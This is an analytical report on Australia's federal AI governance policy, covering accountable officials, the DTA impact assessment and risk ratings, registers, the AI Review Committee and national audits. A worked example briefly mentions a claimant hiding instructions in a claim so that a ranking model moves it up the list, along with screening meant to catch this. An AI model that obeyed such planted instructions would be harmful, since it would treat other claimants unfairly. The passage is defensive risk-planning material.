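A good risk culture depends partly on somebody being able to object, which is harder when one executive both proposes a system and decides whether the agency has met the policy's requirements. A subordinate with doubts then has to challenge the same boss on both the proposal and the compliance decision. An executive in both roles will probably also feel more pressure to approve a system than to refuse it, because ministers and colleagues are more likely to notice a successful launch than a harm that never happened.

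Finance's pack warns of the opposite risk, that an accountable official who is also the chief AI officer may focus too much on compliance and "risk aversion", which would stifle innovation. Both outcomes are possible, and which is more likely depends on the executive and on what the agency head rewards. That part of the pack does not discuss whether enthusiasm could weaken the controls, which is a strange omission given the policy's purpose.

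Appointing different people as accountable official and chief AI officer does not guarantee that they are independent of each other. At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, iTnews found that the chief information officer was the accountable official and that the chief AI officer reported to him. This puts the person responsible for governance above the person promoting AI, which is safer than the reverse. But a chief information officer usually wants technology projects to succeed, and the chief AI officer is supposed to challenge existing practice while reporting to him. The National Archives separates the roles more clearly, at least on paper. According to ANU Cybernetics, the Archives' head of technology is the chief AI officer, and its chief information and data governance officer is the accountable official.

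### How much flexibility small agencies need

Social Cyber's *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS*, an editorial on the two roles, argues that so much flexibility will produce inconsistent arrangements across the public service. If a busy chief information officer takes on the AI role, other priorities may take precedence. If an agency spreads the work across several teams without clear boundaries, it may be less clear who is accountable for the results. The editorial therefore calls for a dedicated way to monitor, audit and report on how agencies perform.

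It also objects to the order of the deadlines. Agencies had to settle their strategic position on AI by 15 June 2026 but did not need a chief AI officer until the end of that month, so some officers inherited a strategy they had not shaped. The criticism is fair, but the problem is easy to fix because agencies can revise their positions.

The best argument for flexibility is that many federal agencies are small. The Fair Work Commission told iTnews that, given its size and structure, it was unlikely to create a dedicated role. A body with three or four executives could appoint two of them, but they might share an office and report to the same person, and neither might know much about AI. The Department of Finance makes a similar case in *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*, which presents the choice as a deliberate one that should suit each agency.

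This defence does not apply to all the agencies that have combined the roles. IP Australia, for example, has an average staffing level of about 1,100. The Australian Federal Police and the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, also planned to give both roles to one executive, according to iTnews, though neither is short of senior staff.

The government could keep the concession for small agencies and require larger ones to separate the roles. A lighter rule would let one executive hold the roles at any agency, as long as a senior official outside that executive's chain of command had to approve high-risk uses. Under this rule, IP Australia could still have one executive in charge of AI, and a small commission could borrow a reviewer from a larger agency in its portfolio.

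## How an AI use case is assessed

From 15 December 2026, an agency with a new use for AI must check whether the DTA's policy covers it. If the policy applies, the agency has to assess the risks, obtain internal approval and put the agreed safeguards in place before the system goes live. Agency staff do all of this themselves, using a form and guidance from the DTA.

### One system, several uses

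Under the policy, agencies assess individual use cases rather than AI systems as a whole because, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Related frameworks for AI*, applications of the same system can differ in purpose and risk. Using a language model to summarise meeting notes can do little damage, but using the same model to recommend which visa applications to refuse could do a lot.

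The broad definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Some agencies that tried the draft form in 2024 thought the definition could cover old rules-based software not normally called AI.

General-purpose products such as Microsoft Copilot are harder to fit into the scheme because an agency can treat them as one use case or several. Suppose staff use Copilot mainly to summarise meetings, but one team uses it to compare job applicants. If the agency treats Copilot as one use case, the meeting summaries come under the same oversight as the recruitment work. Treating the two uses separately avoids this, but the agency then has to know what its staff do with the product. A new use of a chat assistant can start when one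 employee types a question, with no design phase in which anyone could assess it.

### Which uses are in scope

Officials must make and document the scope decision during the design phase, while they are still working out what the system needs to do. A use case is in scope if it meets any one of these criteria:

- The AI could do more than insignificant harm, whether through normal use, misuse or failure. This covers harm to people and communities, to organisations, to the environment, and to rights that cultural groups such as First Nations peoples hold collectively.
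- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- The public might interact directly with the AI, or feel a significant impact from it or its outputs, without human review.
- The AI's design involves personal or sensitive data, or security classified information.
- The DTA directs that the use carries elevated risk.

The data criterion is the easiest to apply and probably covers the most systems, since much government work involves information about people. The harm criterion is harder to apply because officials must judge possible harm before they have assessed it. But it covers misuse and failure, so an agency cannot leave a system out merely because it is safe when it works properly.

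The DTA narrowed the criterion on decisions after the 2024 pilot, in which 21 agencies tested a draft of the assessment form. The draft had covered any AI that materially influenced decision-making, and the DTA's records of the feedback show that agencies thought this could include most of what government does. The final wording refers to administrative decisions, such as granting a payment or refusing a licence.

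The last criterion gives the DTA an unusual power to bring a use into scope even if the agency disagrees. The agency must then assess the use and meet the duties that result from the rating, but the DTA still cannot stop the use.

Deciding whether an AI use case is in scope requires particular care in seven areas: employment decisions, automation of discretionary decisions, justice and democratic processes, law enforcement and border control (including profiling), health, education, and critical infrastructure. A use case in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk or even in scope. For example, a tool that books rooms for a hospital regulator might meet none of the criteria.

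The policy also excludes incidental uses and early experiments, but the exclusion for experiments has limits. An experiment with real claimants' medical records would probably not qualify, because of the added privacy risk, and neither would one that locked in design decisions affecting the later system. Once an agency is likely to go ahead with the use, it should apply the policy even if it is still experimenting.

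An agency can adopt an out-of-scope use without the assessment, but it must still follow privacy, security and other existing rules. It also has to check the scope again if the use changes materially. For example, a tool that only searches published reports would need a new check if the agency later connected it to case files.

### The twelve sections of the form

The agency must complete an impact assessment for an in-scope use, normally with the DTA's impact assessment tool. An assessing officer fills in the form and coordinates the work. An approving officer, who needs "appropriate authority" but no particular rank, approves the assessment and its risk ratings. The accountable use case owner can also hold one of these two roles.

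The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) follows the same twelve sections as the form:

| Section | What officials have to work out |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic information | What the AI does, who is responsible for it and which scope criteria it meets |
| 2. Purpose and expected benefits | The problem, the people affected, the benefits and any alternatives without AI |
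| 3. Inherent risk assessment | A rating in each of eight risk categories |
| 4. Threshold assessment outcome | Whether the assessment can stop here |
| 5. Fairness | What fairness means for this use and how to measure it |
| 6. Reliability and safety | Data, testing, monitoring and how to switch the system off |
| 7. Privacy protection and security | How to protect personal information and the system itself |
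| 8. Transparency and explainability | Consultation, records, disclosure and explanations |
| 9. Contestability | How people learn that AI affected them and how they can challenge the result |
| 10. Human-centred values | Diversity and human rights |
| 11. Accountability | Who remains responsible for decisions made with AI |
| 12. Use case review and next steps | Legal checks, residual risk and any review by a governing body |

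Sections 5 to 11 cover seven of the eight AI Ethics Principles. The remaining principle (human, societal and environmental wellbeing) comes up in section 2, under expected benefits. That section also requires officials to describe their problem without mentioning AI, then outline ways of solving it without AI, which might be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

The first four sections are a threshold assessment. If every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend stopping there, and the approving officer can endorse the use. If any risk is medium or high, the agency can complete the full assessment, change the scope or function of the use until every risk is low, or abandon the use.

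The full assessment calls for a lot of detail. On reliability, for example, the guidance recommends measurable acceptance criteria, which are test results that would show the agency has a particular harm under control. It also recommends a plan for detecting "drift", a change after launch in the data a system receives or in the patterns within that data. For legal advice, however, agencies are asked only for the subject, because an agency that copies the advice into the form could lose its right to keep it confidential.

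Agencies should start the assessment at the design stage and must finish it before deployment. They must also apply the agreed treatments by then, so the assessment could not rely on a safeguard planned for six months after launch.

### How the risk ratings work

Inherent risk, as the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines it, is the risk before the agency adds new controls, with only its existing baseline or standard controls in place. Residual risk is what remains after the new controls. Officials rate inherent risk in eight categories:

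1. reduced access to government services, or less inclusive services;
2. unfair discrimination;
3. stereotyping or demeaning representations;
4. harm to individuals, communities, groups, organisations or the environment;
5. privacy concerns;
6. security concerns arising from the data;
7. security concerns arising from the AI system or its source;
8. damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence.

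For each category, the officer estimates how likely the problem is and how serious it would be, then reads the rating from a matrix. The matrix below comes from an earlier version of the method, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The percentages come from the 2024 pilot's likelihood scale in the DTA's *Risk consequence rating advice*. An agency doing a real assessment must use the scale and matrix in the current form.

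| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

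Only six of the 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence are rated low, and a risk with a major or severe consequence is never rated low, however unlikely it is. An agency would therefore find it hard to end the assessment at the threshold stage for a system that could do serious damage, unless it understated the damage.

The overall rating is the highest rating in any category. This is a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, because an average could hide one dangerous category among seven harmless ones. It is less useful for comparing systems, since a system with one high risk gets the same overall rating as a system with eight.

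Officials use the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* to help rate how serious a consequence would be. For privacy, the table runs from data-handling errors that compromise no sensitive information to the potential exposure of sensitive information about a vast number of people. The table measures harm largely by how many people are affected, which makes catastrophic harm to one person difficult to rate. In the harm category, a minor consequence involves "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public", while a major one involves significant public harm and potentially lasting damage. A mistake that leaves one family homeless is isolated but not mild, and because the table's examples are only illustrative, an officer can and should rate it as major.

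### A worked example: sorting hardship claims

A hypothetical agency pays emergency grants to people in financial hardship and has a backlog of claims. It wants a language model to read the claims and rank them by urgency. Human assessors would work down the list and decide every claim. The agency already has staff log-ins, secure hosting and ordinary privacy rules, but no limit on how long a claim can wait.

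The use is clearly in scope. It involves personal data, and a mistake could cause more than insignificant harm. The model's ordering of claims also takes effect before anyone has checked it, so a claimant near the bottom could be significantly affected without human review. Whether the model materially influences a decision is more debatable, since it affects when the assessor decides rather than what. The officer can tick the criteria that fit.

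The table gives one plausible set of ratings, using the earlier matrix. Each cell shows likelihood, consequence and the resulting rating.

| Risk category | What could go wrong | Before new controls | After new controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and inclusion | People who write little, or in limited English, wait longer | Possible, moderate: **medium** | Unlikely, minor: **low** |
| Discrimination | The model consistently ranks some groups too low | Possible, moderate: **medium** | Unlikely, moderate: **medium** |
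| Stereotyping | The order reflects stereotypes, though staff see no text from the model | Unlikely, minor: **low** | Unchanged: **low** |
| Harm | An urgent claim waits so long that a family loses its home | Possible, major: **high** | Unlikely, major: **medium** |
| Privacy | A supplier receives details about health or family that it does not need | Unlikely, moderate: **medium** | Rare, moderate: **low** |
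| Security of data | An attacker obtains stored claims | Rare, moderate: **low** | Unchanged: **low** |
| Security of the system | A claimant hides instructions to the model in a claim to move up the list | Possible, minor: **medium** | Unlikely, minor: **low** |
| Reputation | Reports of missed emergencies damage public confidence | Possible, moderate: **medium** | Unlikely, moderate: **medium** |

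The overall inherent rating is high only because of the harm category. The officer might reasonably hesitate between rating the likelihood of that harm as "unlikely", which would give a medium rating, and "possible", which gives a high one. In such cases, the DTA advises choosing the higher rating.

The agency then adds four controls. An assessor must open every claim within two working days, whatever its place in the order. Claims that report violence, homelessness or a lack of food bypass the model and go straight to an assessor. Each week, assessors rank a random sample of claims without seeing the model's order, and the agency compares the results for different groups of claimants. Finally, before the model reads a claim, software removes names and account numbers and flags any text that looks like an instruction to the model.

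The first two controls make a long wait for an urgent claim less likely. The weekly comparison should reveal bias, though only after it has affected some people. Together, the controls reduce the highest remaining rating to medium. Under the guidance, the officer chooses an overall residual rating from a summary of the medium and high risks. The guidance does not repeat the highest-rating rule for this step, but applying it gives a residual rating of medium.

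Better detection alone could not lower the harm category to low, because even a rare chance of major harm is rated medium. The agency would have to reduce the damage a mistake can do. For example, it could make a small emergency payment to every claimant on the day they claim, so that a bad ranking would delay only the rest of the money.

In the full assessment, officials would also face questions that the ratings cannot settle, such as how to define fairness. "Individual fairness" means that two equally urgent claims get similar places in the order, while "group fairness" means that different groups of claimants have similar outcomes. The two can conflict if one group has more urgent claims than another. The guidance recommends that officials consult the people affected, choose a definition suited to the use and record why they chose it. Individual fairness looks more suitable for this system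 because the list exists to find the most urgent claims, with a comparison across groups as a check.

The agency should also tell claimants about the model. Under the guidance, agencies should notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on them. "Administrative action" includes failing to make a decision, so the guidance arguably covers a claim left unread. The simplest approach would be for the claim form to explain the sorting and how to ask for a faster review.

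### What a high rating commits an agency to

The agency in the example has reduced its risk to medium, but it still has to treat the system as high-risk. This is because the policy ties its extra duties to the inherent rating. Under the Digital Transformation Agency rules, the agency must:

- report the use to its accountable official, with the reasons for the high rating, the proposed mitigations and the residual risks;
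- put the use under a designated board or a senior executive, whichever suits the size and scope of the agency;
- set up a review at least every 12 months once it decides to deploy the system, as well as notifying the DTA.

The review must show the board or executive whether the system is working as intended and whether the agency is managing the risks effectively. It must also cover whether the impact assessment needs revision. For a medium-risk use, the agency only has to consider whether a board or senior executive would help. Every in-scope use needs regular monitoring, whatever its risk rating.

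Tying the duties to inherent risk makes sense because controls can fail. Busy assessors might stop doing the weekly comparison, or managers might relax the two-day limit during a surge in claims. If adding controls had removed the duties, no board would be required to ask whether the controls still worked. The drawback is that an agency gets no relief from these duties for adding good controls. But the duties are light for a system that could leave a family homeless, and the controls are worth having even without that relief.

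In the 2024 pilot, by contrast, officials using the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* rated nine risks after allowing for mitigations that were planned or already in place. The hardship system might have received a much lower rating at the threshold if its agency had planned enough controls. One of the nine risks, influence over decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment, is now a scope criterion instead of a risk category.

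An agency can still reduce the inherent rating by changing what the system does. If the model only corrected spelling in the claims and did not affect their order, most of the risk would disappear. Some features are harder to classify because they could count as either part of the system's function or a control. An agency might argue for a lower inherent rating on the grounds that the two-day limit is part of how its service works, or that it is already a standard control. The definitions do not settle this. A reasonable test would be to count a safeguard as standard only if the agency had it before the AI project and would keep it without the project.

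The assessment rules also set no maximum residual risk rating, so an agency can proceed with a high residual risk if it accepts that risk through its own approval process. Under the guidance, officials should weigh the expected benefits before deciding whether to proceed.

### Agencies rate themselves

The officer who fills in the form may work in the team that wants the system. That officer has an incentive to rate the risk low, because a high rating means more work for the team and review by a board that could reject the system. Agencies in the pilot also found the ratings too subjective, and less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook unfamiliar risks.

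The DTA's main safeguard is review by a second person, the approving officer, who has to confirm that the analysis supports the recommendation. The DTA also advises officials to consult colleagues and experts, record their assumptions and consider the perspectives of marginalised groups, whose experience they may not share. It suggests spreading responsibilities among several people where feasible. However, expert consultation is not compulsory, and the approving officer can come from the same part of the agency.

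After the pilot, the DTA said it would consider a checklist of features that would automatically raise a use above low risk. The December 2025 guidance relies on judgement instead. A checklist would have been harder to evade. It could, for instance, have ruled out a low-risk rating for any system that affects how soon someone in crisis receives money. It would also have produced some false alarms, but a false alarm at this stage only means filling in a longer form.

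### The likelihoods are guesses

Likelihood is probably the least reliable number in the method. A new system has no failure data to base an estimate on, and the pilot's scale put everything from 31 to 60 per cent in one band. In the hardship example, raising the estimated likelihood of serious harm from 30 to 31 per cent changes the overall rating from medium to high.

The likelihood rating also depends on whether the percentage covers a single claim or a year of claims. Suppose the agency receives 50,000 claims a year, and one in every 10,000 leads to serious harm because the model ranks it too low. For a single claim, the chance is 0.01 per cent, which is "rare". If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such case in a year is more than 99 per cent, which is "almost certain". The guidance refers to the risk "occurring for your AI use case", so the yearly figure fits better.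 But the pilot's scale refers only to the "foreseeable future", so two officers could choose different periods and reach different ratings.

The residual rating in the example assumes that serious harm is "unlikely", meaning it has a chance of 30 per cent or less over a year. By the same arithmetic, the system would have to cause serious harm in no more than about one claim in 140,000. A test on several hundred old claims could not demonstrate a rate that low.

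When officials are unsure of a rating, the DTA asks them to choose the higher one and revisit it when new information arrives. Testing and pilots can provide some of that information before launch, and monitoring can provide more afterwards. The higher-rating rule is the most valuable of these safeguards because it works even when the agency has no data, but it doesn't help when an official is confident in a wrong rating.

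### Suppliers can change the model

Many agencies will use models that a supplier hosts and updates. An update can change how the model ranks claims even if the agency has changed nothing. The approved assessment would then describe an earlier version of the model.

An agency must check and update its assessment when there is a material change in the scope, usage or operation of the use case. The Digital Transformation Agency says the relevant officer or governing body must approve any resulting changes to the assessment. The policy is less strict about changes the agency did not initiate, saying that agencies "should" monitor vendor changes and "could" use contracts to obtain information about updates. A supplier's update might count as a material change in operation, but the agency can only reassess the use case if it notices the update.

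The guidance advises buyers to find out how the supplier handles versions of the model, clarify who is responsible for monitoring and validation, and confirm what they can do if the system produces harmful results. Events such as system upgrades may also call for a change to the monitoring plan.

For the hardship system, the most useful protection would be a contract that fixed the model version or required notice before a change. The agency could then rerun its acceptance tests and compare how each version ranked the same past claims. The annual review of high-risk uses is too infrequent to provide this protection, because a supplier might change a model several times between reviews.

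### Agencies can use their own process

An agency can make the assessment part of an internal process instead of using the DTA's form, provided that process includes all the provisions of the impact assessment tool, is consistent, and gives the same or a higher result for both inherent and residual risk. The agency must also be able to revise its process when the DTA updates the tool.

This flexibility is useful because agencies may already assess privacy, security and project risk, and officials who have to answer the same question on several forms are likely to take them less seriously. The Department of Social Services, for example, was developing a formal AI governance framework in January 2026. According to the department's *AI Transparency Statement*, the framework would require staff to assess every AI use case under the DTA's policy.

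Each agency judges for itself whether its process is equivalent to the DTA's, which is a weakness. Copying the DTA's questions into another form is easy, but the results depend on how officials define likelihood, apply the matrix and combine the ratings. An agency could test equivalence by assessing the same ten projects with both methods and checking whether its own ever gave a lower rating, though the policy does not require or recommend this.

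Officials can reach different ratings for the same system depending on whether they use the DTA's pilot framework or its current impact assessment tool. Unlike the current tool, the pilot form allowed for planned controls in its ratings, so an official using it could reach a lower rating. According to a copy of the Department of Finance's AI statement kept by ANU Cybernetics, the department applies both.

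### Does the form suit AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. It might search a database, update a record and send an email without a person approving each step. Agents fall within the policy because the OECD definition covers systems with different levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence virtual environments. But the guidance has no separate section on agents.

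Much of the form still applies to AI agents. Officials can name the person with authority to stop the system, prepare to disengage it quickly and plan how to keep records of its actions. The guidance also highly recommends security measures such as multi-factor authentication or privileged access for AI systems. The eight risk categories are broad enough to cover most of the damage an agent could do.

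The form is less suited to AI agents where it assumes that a person will read an output before it is acted on. To prevent overreliance, for example, the guidance suggests reminding users to check the AI's work and offering them several options. These measures help an assessor reviewing a ranked list but do little if an agent has already sent a letter.

Suppose the agency in the example replaced its sorting model with an agent that also asked claimants for missing documents and closed claims when nobody replied. Closing a claim is an administrative action with a direct effect on the claimant, so the agency would need to revise its assessment and seek legal advice on its authority to automate that step. It would also need answers to questions that the form does not put directly:

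- Which systems can the agent read, and which can it change?
- Which actions need a person's approval?
- Can staff reverse each action, and how quickly?
- What happens if a document from a claimant contains instructions that the agent follows?

Agents also make it harder to define a use case. Staff might give an agent a new task with a single sentence, or a technician might connect it to one more database. Either could be a material change in scope, but neither looks much like a new project. An agency could deal with this by recording an agent's permissions in the assessment and doing another check whenever one is added.

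The DTA allows such additions. For highly complex or novel uses, agencies should consider whether the tool misses any impacts, assess those impacts, and seek technical or legal advice where appropriate. They should also report gaps in the tool to the DTA. Each agency therefore has to work out what is special about AI agents, and a small agency is unlikely to do this well. A short DTA supplement on permissions, approvals and reversibility would be more reliable than having dozens of agencies write their own.

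## Who checks the agencies

Each agency rates the risks of its own AI and decides whether to go ahead. The DTA learns about some of these decisions, a new committee of senior officials advises on a few, and the Auditor-General examines a handful of agencies afterwards, but none of the three can stop an agency from using a system.

### The register of AI uses

By 15 December 2026, each agency that the policy binds must have an internal register of its in-scope use cases. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for accountability sets the minimum contents:

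| Subject | What the agency must record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, reference number, and a description of what the AI does, its business objective and any underlying product |
| Technology | Type of AI, and whether the agency has applied the DTA's technical standard fully, partly or not at all |
| Use | Domain (the area of government work), usage pattern (the kind of task the AI does), and whether the use is at the "discover", "operate" or "retire" stage |
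| Responsibility | The owner's name and email address |
| Risk | The scope criteria that the use meets, its inherent and residual ratings, and the date of the latest assessment |
| Reviews, for high inherent risk only | Dates of the last review and the next one |

The DTA could use this information to list the high-risk uses across the agencies under the policy, find overdue reviews, or notice that two agencies had given the same product very different ratings. The entry on the technical standard is also useful because agencies don't have to follow that standard but must tell the DTA when they haven't.

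The register leaves out the reasons behind the ratings. The entry for the hypothetical system that sorts hardship claims would give its inherent risk as high and its residual risk as medium, but it would leave out the rule that staff must open every claim within two days, which accounts for much of the difference. The minimum fields also omit how many people a system affects and whether it has already gone wrong. The DTA would have to ask the agency for this information.

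Agencies must share the register with the DTA every six months, "commencing from when they create the register". An agency that finishes its register on the last permitted day might send a copy at once, or read the rule as giving it until June 2027. After that, the DTA's copy can be almost six months out of date. If a medium-risk system goes live the day after an agency sends its register, the DTA might not learn of it until the next copy arrives. The public might not learn of it from the register at all, because the standard requires agencies to share the register only with the DTA.

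### Notices of high-risk uses

After a decision to deploy a high-risk use, an accountable official sends the DTA a notice, which should arrive sooner than the register. But the standard sets no deadline in days, so the official could send the notice months before launch or shortly after it.

The notice could be useful even though it is not meant to stop a launch. If one agency reports a tool that screens grant applications, the DTA can put that agency in touch with another that found a problem with a similar tool. But this depends on DTA staff reading the notices and following up, and the standard doesn't commit them to reply.

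The duty to report also depends on the agency's own risk rating. If an official underrates a system as medium-risk, the official does not have to report it, and the DTA would see it only as another medium-risk entry in the register.

### What the DTA can do about a breach

The standard specifies no penalty for an agency that sends its register late, leaves a system out of it or fails to report a high-risk use. Since the DTA is not a regulator, it has to rely on persuasion and on other people's authority.

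The DTA can demand information from an agency's accountable official and bring a particular use of AI into the policy's scope. If the official ignores it, the DTA could write to the head of the agency, who has a legal duty to govern consistently with government policy, or raise the matter with the finance minister. It could also consider the agency's record when advising ministers on its next funding proposal, though the policy does not formally link the two.

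The duty to publish transparency statements is the only real test so far. Information Age reported that dozens of agencies missed the February 2025 deadline. By July 2026, according to the DTA's Lucy Poole, all the agencies under the duty had complied, and another 21 had published statements voluntarily. So the DTA achieved compliance without penalties, but after the policy's deadline.

The registers will be harder to check than the AI statements. Anyone could see online that an agency had no statement, and journalists did look. Hardly anyone outside an agency can see that its register omits a system or understates a risk, so the embarrassment that probably helped in 2025 won't help here. The DTA will also receive registers from about a hundred agencies in a year when it expects its own staff to shrink. It has tried to strengthen its AI team, though. According to iTnews, it advertised eight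 AI-related positions in January 2026, including one for a data analyst.

### The AI Review Committee

In November 2025, the government promised a further check. The DTA (2025) announced that high-risk uses "will be sent" to an AI Review Committee, which the agency would manage. The DTA's *Trust*, a chapter of the APS AI Plan, states that the committee's recommendations would be non-binding.

Setting it up took most of a year. In January 2026 the DTA was still looking for someone to establish and run the committee, and Poole, then acting chief executive, expected to have more to report by the middle of the year. On 22 June the DTA (2026) announced that the committee existed and named its six members:

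- Chris Fechner, chief executive of the DTA, who chairs it;
- Kate Conroy, general manager of the AI Safety Institute in the industry department;
- Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner;
- Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator;
- Jo Talbot, an acting deputy commissioner at the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal workforce;
- Andrew Watson, deputy commissioner and chief data officer at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO).

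All six members of the federal AI oversight committee hold government posts. In late 2025, iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* had already reported that the Department of Finance would choose candidates from within the public service.

The members know privacy, cyber security and large data systems well, but most of them work for agencies that are promoting or using AI. Fechner chairs the committee, which may have to conclude that his own agency's assessment form missed something. Watson is now chief data officer at the ATO, which made the holder of that post its accountable official in 2024, so he has relevant experience, including of a critical audit. Kind is the most clearly independent of the agencies seeking advice, though her position could become awkward if someone later complained to her office about a system she had advised on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman,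 who investigates complaints about federal administration, is not a member, although under the plan the committee was to draw on the Ombudsman's guidance.

The committee is meant to advise, before deployment, on new uses that have a high residual risk or that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also look at a serious AI incident once the agency has finished its own response. The DTA's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the advice as non-binding and leaves agencies responsible for managing their risks.

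### Which uses the committee will see

Consultation with the committee depends on residual risk, while notices to the DTA and yearly reviews depend on inherent risk. The hardship system's inherent risk was high and its residual risk was medium, so its agency would have to notify the DTA but would not have to consult the committee unless it decided that the system was unusually sensitive or new.

A high threshold limits how many uses of AI the committee has to review. Under the timetable in the APS AI Plan, which the Digital Transformation Agency published, a mature committee would meet every six weeks, or about nine times a year. If a hundred agencies each sent it two uses a year, the members would have to review more than 20 at every meeting, on top of their ordinary jobs, and could give each one only a few minutes.

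But the threshold selects the wrong agencies. An agency that reports a high residual risk has admitted that its controls are not enough, and it probably knows it needs help. An agency that wrongly trusts its controls is more worrying, because it can rate the remaining risk as medium and never reach the committee. Officials also have a reason to choose the lower rating, since it lets them avoid a six-week wait. A threshold based on inherent risk would make this harder, because officials could not avoid review by promising new safeguards. The committee could then keep its workload down by reading short summaries of most cases and discussing only a few.

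It is also unclear how firm the duty to consult is. In November 2025 the DTA wrote that high-risk uses would go to the committee, but the June 2026 announcement only lists the subjects the committee advises on. It does not require agencies to seek that advice or to explain why they reject it. The plan's timetable includes changes to the policy and the assessment form to take account of the committee, and these could clarify whether agencies must seek its advice. A further rule could require agencies to record their reasons for rejecting advice, while leaving the decision with them.

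The committee's first meeting was due in late June, and the DTA promised to publish the committee's terms of reference afterwards, along with communiqués from later meetings. The committee is scheduled to review one or two high-risk projects in late 2026, then every high-risk case by early 2027. On that schedule it should be reviewing its first cases now, and it is too early to judge whether agencies will listen to it.

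### How New South Wales does it

The state of New South Wales (NSW) also has an AI Review Committee, with a stricter rule. State agencies must submit any system that the state's assessment framework rates as high or critical risk, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

| | Federal committee | NSW committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | High residual risk | High or critical risk under the state framework |
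| Who or what produces the rating | Agency officials, using a matrix and their own judgement | An assessment tool, from the agency's answers |
| Must agencies submit such uses? | The June 2026 announcement includes no explicit duty | Yes |
| Members | Six, all from government | Twelve, mostly from outside government |
| Is the advice binding? | No | No |

The members of the state's committee include university researchers, an insurance company's privacy chief and the head of a non-profit AI research institute. Ed Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner, chairs it. These outsiders have less to lose than a serving official if they tell a department its project is a bad idea. But they may know less about how a department works, which is presumably why the committee also includes the state's chief digital officer and an assistant police commissioner.

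NSW has also reduced the room for judgement in the rating itself. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* describes a spreadsheet that sorts systems into risk categories based on the agency's answers. The state estimates that this takes under 30 minutes. A public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information or influences advice is automatically high-risk. It then needs privacy, cyber security and legal reviews, and goes to the committee.

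In April 2026 IP Australia, a federal agency, released a chatbot that answers the public's questions about intellectual property, and rated it medium risk. If those answers counted as influencing advice under the NSW tool, the chatbot would be high-risk and would go to the committee. Medium may well be the better rating, since a poor answer about trade marks is unlikely to ruin anyone, but under the NSW rule an outside group could have considered the question.

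Even with an automatic rule, the committee cannot review a system that the agency has never put through the framework. The NSW Auditor-General counted 357 AI tools in 21 of 26 major agencies in 2025, according to a law firm's bulletin on Mondaq. The following year the state's auditors looked more closely at ten agencies with significant AI use. All ten had a register, but IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, and that other AI use was outside any inventory. Federal agencies, which are only now creating their registers, should expect the same problem.

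### The audit of the tax office

The Auditor-General heads the ANAO, which reports to Parliament and is independent of the agencies it examines. By the end of September 2026, the ANAO had published three audits devoted to AI in individual agencies.

| | Australian Taxation Office | IP Australia | Health department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Subject | AI governance across the agency, and the models it built itself | AI tools for examining patents | Management of AI in checking doctors' and other providers' claims |
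| Overall conclusion | Partly effective | Largely effective | Largely effective across the department, partly effective for checking claims |
| Recommendations, all accepted | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The Australian National Audit Office chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) for its first AI audit because the ATO relies heavily on technology. The auditors asked whether the ATO had effective arrangements for governing AI, designing and deploying models, and monitoring the results. They looked at the 14 models the ATO built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, and at its models for work-related expenses.

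The auditors found that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) did not have enough central information about its use of AI to govern it well. Its data ethics framework required an assessment of each model, but in August 2024, 74 per cent of the models in production had no completed assessment. The auditors also found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for the 14 recent models. Its models may still have been excellent, but the ATO had no systematic way to show this or to notice if one got worse.

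The ATO (2025) confirmed on 24 February 2025 that it had accepted every recommendation. It planned to have new AI risk guidance by December 2025 and to be monitoring its models across the whole organisation by December 2026, almost two years after the audit.

The audit did not establish whether the models treated taxpayers correctly. Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh said her office would focus on governance while it built the capability for more technical work, including deeper tests of how AI tools operate in practice. A governance audit is more likely to detect bad committees than a bad model, so it could miss a bad model at an agency whose committees are good.

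### The audit of IP Australia

The June 2026 audit examined individual systems more closely. The ANAO looked at four tools that help IP Australia's staff process patent applications, and for the first time it compared a mature AI model with the DTA's technical standard at every stage of the model's life. The auditors read IP Australia's policies and risk assessments, met its staff, observed the systems in use and tested the processes for developing and deploying the models. The audit cost about A$450,000.

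Auditors concluded that IP Australia's use of AI in the patent process was "largely effective". The agency started early, in 2018, and later applied its newer rules on risk, law and privacy to the four AI tools it already had. It did not use AI to decide the outcome of any application.

IP Australia was using 30 AI tools in May 2026. It had completed and endorsed risk assessments for 13 of them and drafted assessments for five. The other 12 had no documented assessment. A panel of specialists had been reviewing the older tools, but the agency paused this work until it had finished a separate review of its AI governance. The agency's policy also required further reviews every three to 12 months, but it told the auditors that it had not yet done these or worked out what they would involve. None of the patent tools had an up-to-date IT security risk assessment.

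IP Australia's inventory was also incomplete. It left out six commercial generative AI tools for which the agency had bought licences, and the registers did not yet identify which uses the DTA's policy covered. This was not a breach, because the agency had until December 2026 to create the register. But the deadline looks less generous given how much IP Australia still had to do after eight years of using AI and more than a year of keeping an inventory.

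In 2019 IP Australia's executive board asked for a plan to track the time savings and quality improvements from AI. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone had started it. Without such figures, the agency could report that staff thought the tools helped, but it could seldom show by how much.

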